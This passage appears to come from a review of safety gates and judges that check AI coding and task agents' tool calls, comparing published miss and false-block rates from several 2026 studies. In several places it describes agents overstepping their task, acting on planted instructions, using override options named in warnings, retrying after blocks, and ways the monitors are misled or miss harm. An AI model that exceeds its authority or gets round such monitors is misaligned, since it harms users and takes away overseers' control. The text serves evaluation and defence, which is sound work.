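The class should also depend on the actual target, not on what the agent believes about it. Grigorev turned on deletion protection, a setting on the database itself that makes Amazon refuse to delete it. This works even if the agent thinks it is deleting a duplicate, but an agent with enough permissions could turn the setting off. Tool labels offer weaker protection. The Model Context Protocol lets a developer mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that these labels are only advisory. Prisma says that when a warning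 stops an automated command, the error message often names the option that overrides it, and agents then use that option.

Coarse classes can interrupt too many harmless runs, as Waghmare and Sufi's rules would have. Counting records or dollars can help by allowing one-record deletions in tables where no single record is critical, but someone still has to identify those tables. Coarse classes can also miss harmful actions. A gate that blocks only irreversible actions would let an agent mute the heart alarms, because one command turns them back on.

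## What tests of predictive gates on AI agents have found

Researchers have tested several gates on AI agents by counting broken rules or actions that people labeled unacceptable. The results are rates of misses and false blocks. None of the tests measures how far the predicted amount of harm was from the true amount, so they don't provide q-errors.

### Giving forecasts more power

Zhao and colleagues asked separately whether forecasts make agents safer, whether the forecasts are right, and whether agents use them, which earlier evaluations had mixed together. To answer the first question, they compared three arrangements.

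- **No prediction.** The agent acts without any forecast.
- **Optional prediction.** The agent can ask a world model what a proposed action would lead to, and then keep or change the action.
- **Blocking.** A predicted-impact gate checks the agent's proposed actions, including any that replace a blocked one.

Four language models acted as agents, and each also served as its own world model, using a prediction method from SafePred. The agents worked in HarnessAudit, which has digital workflows with rules about tools and data, and in IS-Bench, which has simulated household tasks. The table shows each result first without prediction and then with blocking.

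| Acting model | Workflows: safety score | Workflows: completion score | Household: completed safely | Household: failed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% | 21.8% → 17.0% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% | 9.9% → 11.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% | 8.4% → 8.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% | 6.1% → 12.7% |

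Blocking raised the safety score on workflows for all four models, but only Gemini completed more household tasks safely. Blocking also increased the average number of tokens per task from about 135,000 to 850,000 on workflows and from 45,000 to 141,000 on household tasks.

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Zhao and colleagues repeated the workflow comparison with Qwen as the agent and two other models as predictors, and measured Qwen's score without predictions again each time. Its three baseline safety scores were 76.8, 78.8 and 77.4, so a difference of two points can easily arise by chance, and Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is weak evidence. Blocking improved Qwen's score by 8.3 points when Qwen made its own forecasts, but by only 2.7 and 3.7 points with the other predictors. Terra's household percentages are consistent with 200 runs, in which case its drop from 27.5%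 to 26.0% amounts to three runs.

### Forecasts that agents ignore or misread

Forecasts did little good when agents could choose whether to request them. Agents requested one in 25% to 47% of workflow runs and at most 16% of household runs, and Terra never requested one in the household tasks. After seeing a forecast in a workflow, agents changed their next action about nine times in ten, but the recorded share of corrections from unsafe to safe was at most 20%. In all three comparisons, Qwen's safety score was 3.4 to 5.9 points lower with optional forecasts than without them.

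Qian and co-authors had reported similar problems in January 2026 in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary of that work, agents may rarely call a world model or may misinterpret its predictions, and forcing them to use it doesn't consistently help.

A wrong forecast can also reassure an agent. In one run, an agent about to file a compliance report asked for a forecast because it couldn't take the filing back. The world model predicted no violations and put the risk at zero. The agent filed the report unchanged, and the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule. The agent might have filed it even without the forecast.

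Correct warnings often have little effect too. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, tested existing guardrails on tasks with planted instructions. On average, the guardrails detected 58.6% of the attacks, and fewer than 37.3% of those detected were then stopped, which implies that only about a fifth of all attacks were both detected and stopped. Sun and colleagues did better with a guard that tells the agent to proceed, refuse or revise its plan, and explains what to revise. Across their tests, it cut the attack success rate from 74% to 10%.

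A gate with the power to block can stop an agent that doesn't understand the forecast, but the forecast has to be right each time the agent tries again. In one of the household runs by Zhao and colleagues, the agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and returned advice to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. The hazard hadn't changed, and the world model's second forecast mentioned the live strip. But it put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate let the agent pour.

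### High accuracy, low recall

To test whether the forecasts were right, Zhao and colleagues gave seven predictors the first part of recorded runs. The predictors forecast whether the proposed action, or a specific later one, would break a rule. The furthest action they forecast was five actions after the proposed one in workflows and two actions after it in household tasks.

Many predictors had high accuracy but low recall, which is the share of rule-breaking actions that they flagged. This can happen because most actions are harmless, so a predictor that flags few actions is still right most of the time. Recall often fell sharply for steps after the proposed action, even when accuracy didn't. For example, Qwen3.5-27B had lower recall on workflows at every later step than at the first. Recall stayed fairly stable for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, when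 it predicted the later step directly. Zhao and colleagues show these results as curves without listing the values.

Choosing a predictor by its accuracy can be a mistake. Qwen3.5-27B predicted the sixth action on workflows more accurately when it predicted each step in turn than when it predicted the sixth directly, but the step-by-step method caught fewer violations.

The drop in recall resembles the growth of errors over database joins, but these predictors also had to guess what the agent would do next, whereas a query's later steps are fixed. The results may therefore understate how well a world model can predict the delayed effects of a single action.

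### Deliberately wrong forecasts

Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts on workflows to see whether their content mattered. One test reversed the forecasts, so the gate blocked actions the world model predicted were safe and allowed those it predicted were risky. Another replaced the forecasts with the results of running each action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment. Each cell shows the safety score, then the completion score.

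| Information given to the gate | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal forecasts | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed forecasts | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox results | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

All three models got their best safety scores with deliberately reversed forecasts. This is probably because the world model considered most actions safe, so the reversed gate blocked most of them and the agents got almost nothing done. The safety score only subtracts points for violations, so an agent that does nothing gets a full score. For this reason, *Bounded Loops* (2026), which covers gates that check finished work, requires developers to report both error rates.

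So some of a gate's apparent benefit may come just from stopping the agent. The study doesn't show how much of the normal gate's benefit comes from this, because the reversed gate blocked far more actions than the normal one. Researchers could find out by comparing the normal gate with one that blocks the same share of actions at random, but none of these tests did.

In another test, the agent got irrelevant text instead of an explanation, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders, but the gate still used the world model's real judgment of each action. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 and its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9, while both of Gemini's scores fell. The Qwen result suggests that explanations help an agent finish its task. Zhao and colleagues take it as a sign that safety gains don't depend on what the predictions say, but since the gate was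 still using the real judgments, it doesn't suggest that the forecasts were useless.

The sandbox results show that correct information about each action isn't enough either. It made Gemini much safer but made little difference to the other two models, and all three still committed violations. The sandbox checks actions one at a time, and only against the rules its checks cover.

### Predicted and observed effects

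Sandbox results can help much more when a command's text doesn't reveal what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which normally removes old build files and recompiles a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. It might delete only the build folder in one project, but the source code and its history in another.

Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks in which a user asks a coding agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. They paired each one with a safe task that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. They varied the information given to a language model that approves or blocks commands.

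| What the approver had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

This is the most direct comparison of prediction with observation. Four tasks ended in harm with prediction and eight with observation, a difference that could be chance. But the approver blocked 63 of the 102 safe twins when it had predictions, compared with one when it had the observed effects. The predictor had read the files that the command referred to, but Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction still left the approver uncertain, so the approver blocked both the harmful and safe versions. Every task in this test runs a tool whose behavior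 the command doesn't reveal, so the false-block rate may be lower for commands whose effects are plain from their text.

The Caper system observes the effects of each command by running it in an isolated container without network access. It keeps the result if the approver agrees and restores the earlier state if not, much as Cordon does for whole tasks. The sandbox added about half a second per allowed command, and the cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019. A malicious tool could still defeat Caper by detecting the sandbox or delaying the harm, and the tests included no such tool.

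### Judges that check each tool call

In most gates on agents, a language model reads the proposed tool call and decides whether it should run, without simulating anything. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such judges on agents that look for security flaws in computer systems. Each task sets limits, and the quickest way to finish it is to break them. In one task, the agent is allowed to read helpdesk tickets but not to change who owns them, and it finds an internal address that would assign a hidden ticket to its own account.

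Five professional security testers labeled all 4,897 tool calls from 100 runs and judged, by majority vote, that about 377 of them (7.7%) broke the limits. The table shows some of the results, with false-block rates calculated from the published precision and share of calls flagged.

| Judge | What the judge was given besides the call | Missed | False blocks | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
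| GLM-5.2 | General policy | 100% | 0.1% | $0.79 |
| GLM-5.2 | Policy, request and earlier calls | 12.8% | 7.2% | $3.22 |
| GLM-5.2 | Policy and everything so far | 13.8% | 6.4% | $6.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Policy and request | 5.8% | 12.5% | $4.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Policy and request | 19.2% | 9.2% | $2.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Policy and everything so far | 56.4% | 2.6% | $8.07 |

Seven of the eight judges missed more than 95% of the violations when given only the general policy, because the limits were in the user's request. This is consistent with the three deletions described earlier, where the harm depended more on the target and the circumstances than on the command.

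These figures also show that accuracy is a poor measure of how well a gate catches violations. GLM-5.2 judged 92.2% of the calls correctly when it caught no violations, and 93.0% when it had the full record and caught 86% of the violations.

Giving the judge more context didn't always make it safer. Sonnet missed 19% of violations when it had only the policy and the request, but 56% when it had the whole run. Opus also missed more with the whole run, about 16%. It isn't clear why.

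Caldwell and colleagues recommend giving Opus both the policy and the request when a violation would be very damaging. At its false-block rate, this setup would block four or five harmless calls in a run of median length (about 38 calls). Some of the errors may be matters of opinion, since the five experts were unanimous on only 88% of the calls. Nobody tried to deceive the judges, and each setup ran only once.

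### Classifiers that developers already use

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for gates in their coding agents. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a classifier replaces most permission requests to the user. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' output or the agent's explanations. A quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a second stage reasons about the flagged actions.

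Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the gate's first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary calls by employees. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4% but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the full system missed 5.7%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it, so a better forecast of consequences wouldn't have prevented these misses. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) might not mean that the agent can overwrite the project's history.

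Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports newer figures from a study with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, while auto mode blocked 937, missing 11%. Testers who had already answered at least 50 requests blocked only about 5%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, but the gap is so large that auto mode is very likely safer than a person who approves requests out of habit. Anthropic also reports that improvements to the classifier reduced its miss rate from 12% to 7% on attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization.

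OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar gate called Auto-review, which checks only actions that would leave the agent's sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the gate missed 9.7% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task and 0.7% of cases with planted instructions that led to leaks or hostile code. It approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. They also found ways to mislead it into approving commands and warn against treating it as a guarantee.

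Other researchers' tests of auto mode are much less favorable. On the 102 dangerous tasks by Wu and colleagues, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced its classifier. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test that varied how much an action could affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond the agent's authority (115 of 142) and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. One reason for the misses is that auto mode lets agents edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier. But even among the kinds of action that the classifier does check, it missed 70% of those that went beyond the agent's authority.

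The same product's miss rate ranges from 5.7% to 81%, depending on the test. A published miss rate depends on both the gate and the harmful actions used to test it, so it can't be applied to an agent that makes different mistakes.

After a block, auto mode lets the agent try another approach, but it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the gate has a 17% miss rate and its errors are independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of three equally harmful attempts gets through. The chance is likely lower in practice, because a classifier that misreads the user's permission once will probably repeat the mistake.

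### How rare a miss these tests could detect

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, tested a guard that checks each tool call and ends the run the first time it blocks one. The agent used written instructions, called skills, that helped it with ordinary tasks but also made it more likely to carry out harmful requests. On long computer tasks, the guard cut the share of harmful goals the agent achieved from 55.4% to 3.1%, but the agent still did something unsafe in 20.0% of runs. The guard often stopped the agent only after its first unsafe action.

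The following table lists the miss rates. The last column shows what the 95% upper confidence limit on each miss rate would have been if the gate had missed nothing.

| Gate and test | Harmful cases | Missed | False blocks | Lowest rate the test could establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, planted commands | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported | 0.3% |
| Auto mode, artificial data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
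| Claude Opus 4.8 on ScopeJudge | 377 | 5.8% | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| GLM-5.2 on ScopeJudge, with earlier calls | 377 | 12.8% | 7.2% | 0.8% |
| Guard by Zhang and colleagues, household tasks | 150 | 44% | Not reported | 2.0% |
| Auto mode, stress test | 142 | 81% | 19.8% | 2.1% |
| Auto mode, harm hidden in tools | 102 | 63% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Approver with predicted effects | 102 | 3.9% | 61.8% | 2.9% |
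| Approver with observed effects (Caper) | 102 | 7.8% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| SeerGuard, recorded phone sessions | 102 | 21% | 40% | 2.9% |
| Guard by Zhang and colleagues, tool tasks | 101 | 6.9% | Not reported | 2.9% |
| Guard by Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | 65 | 20% | Not reported | 4.5% |
| Auto mode, real overstepping | 52 | 17% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Auto-review, artificial overstepping | Not reported | 9.7% | 0.9% | – |
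| Auto-review, planted instructions | Not reported | 0.7% | 0.9% | – |

For both the tasks with hidden harm and the guard by Zhang and colleagues, the table gives the share of tasks in which harm or an unsafe action occurred. The true miss rates are higher because agents don't attempt the harmful action in every task.

The largest test could confirm a miss rate no lower than about 1 in 350, and confirming a target of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmful cases. The measured miss rates are far above that target, so the small number of cases isn't the main obstacle yet. The 52 real actions are enough to show that auto mode's miss rate on such actions is probably between 9% and 30%. Larger tests will become important once a gate catches every harmful case in the small ones.

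Some of the tests are also smaller than they look. The 102 dangerous tasks come from only 13 projects, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used with the 1,053 testers. Anthropic also reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack its models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode, but these were ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. If attempts within a scenario tend to have the same outcome, the result rules out only success rates above about 4%. The result also reveals little about the gate, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without it.

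None of the tests gives separate miss rates for minor and severe harms, so they can't show whether gates fail more often on the worst actions. Trębacz and colleagues come closest. When they added destructive deletions and data tampering to the cases with planted instructions, Auto-review's miss rate rose from 0.7% to 9.8%. They say it allowed most of these because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with those ratings.
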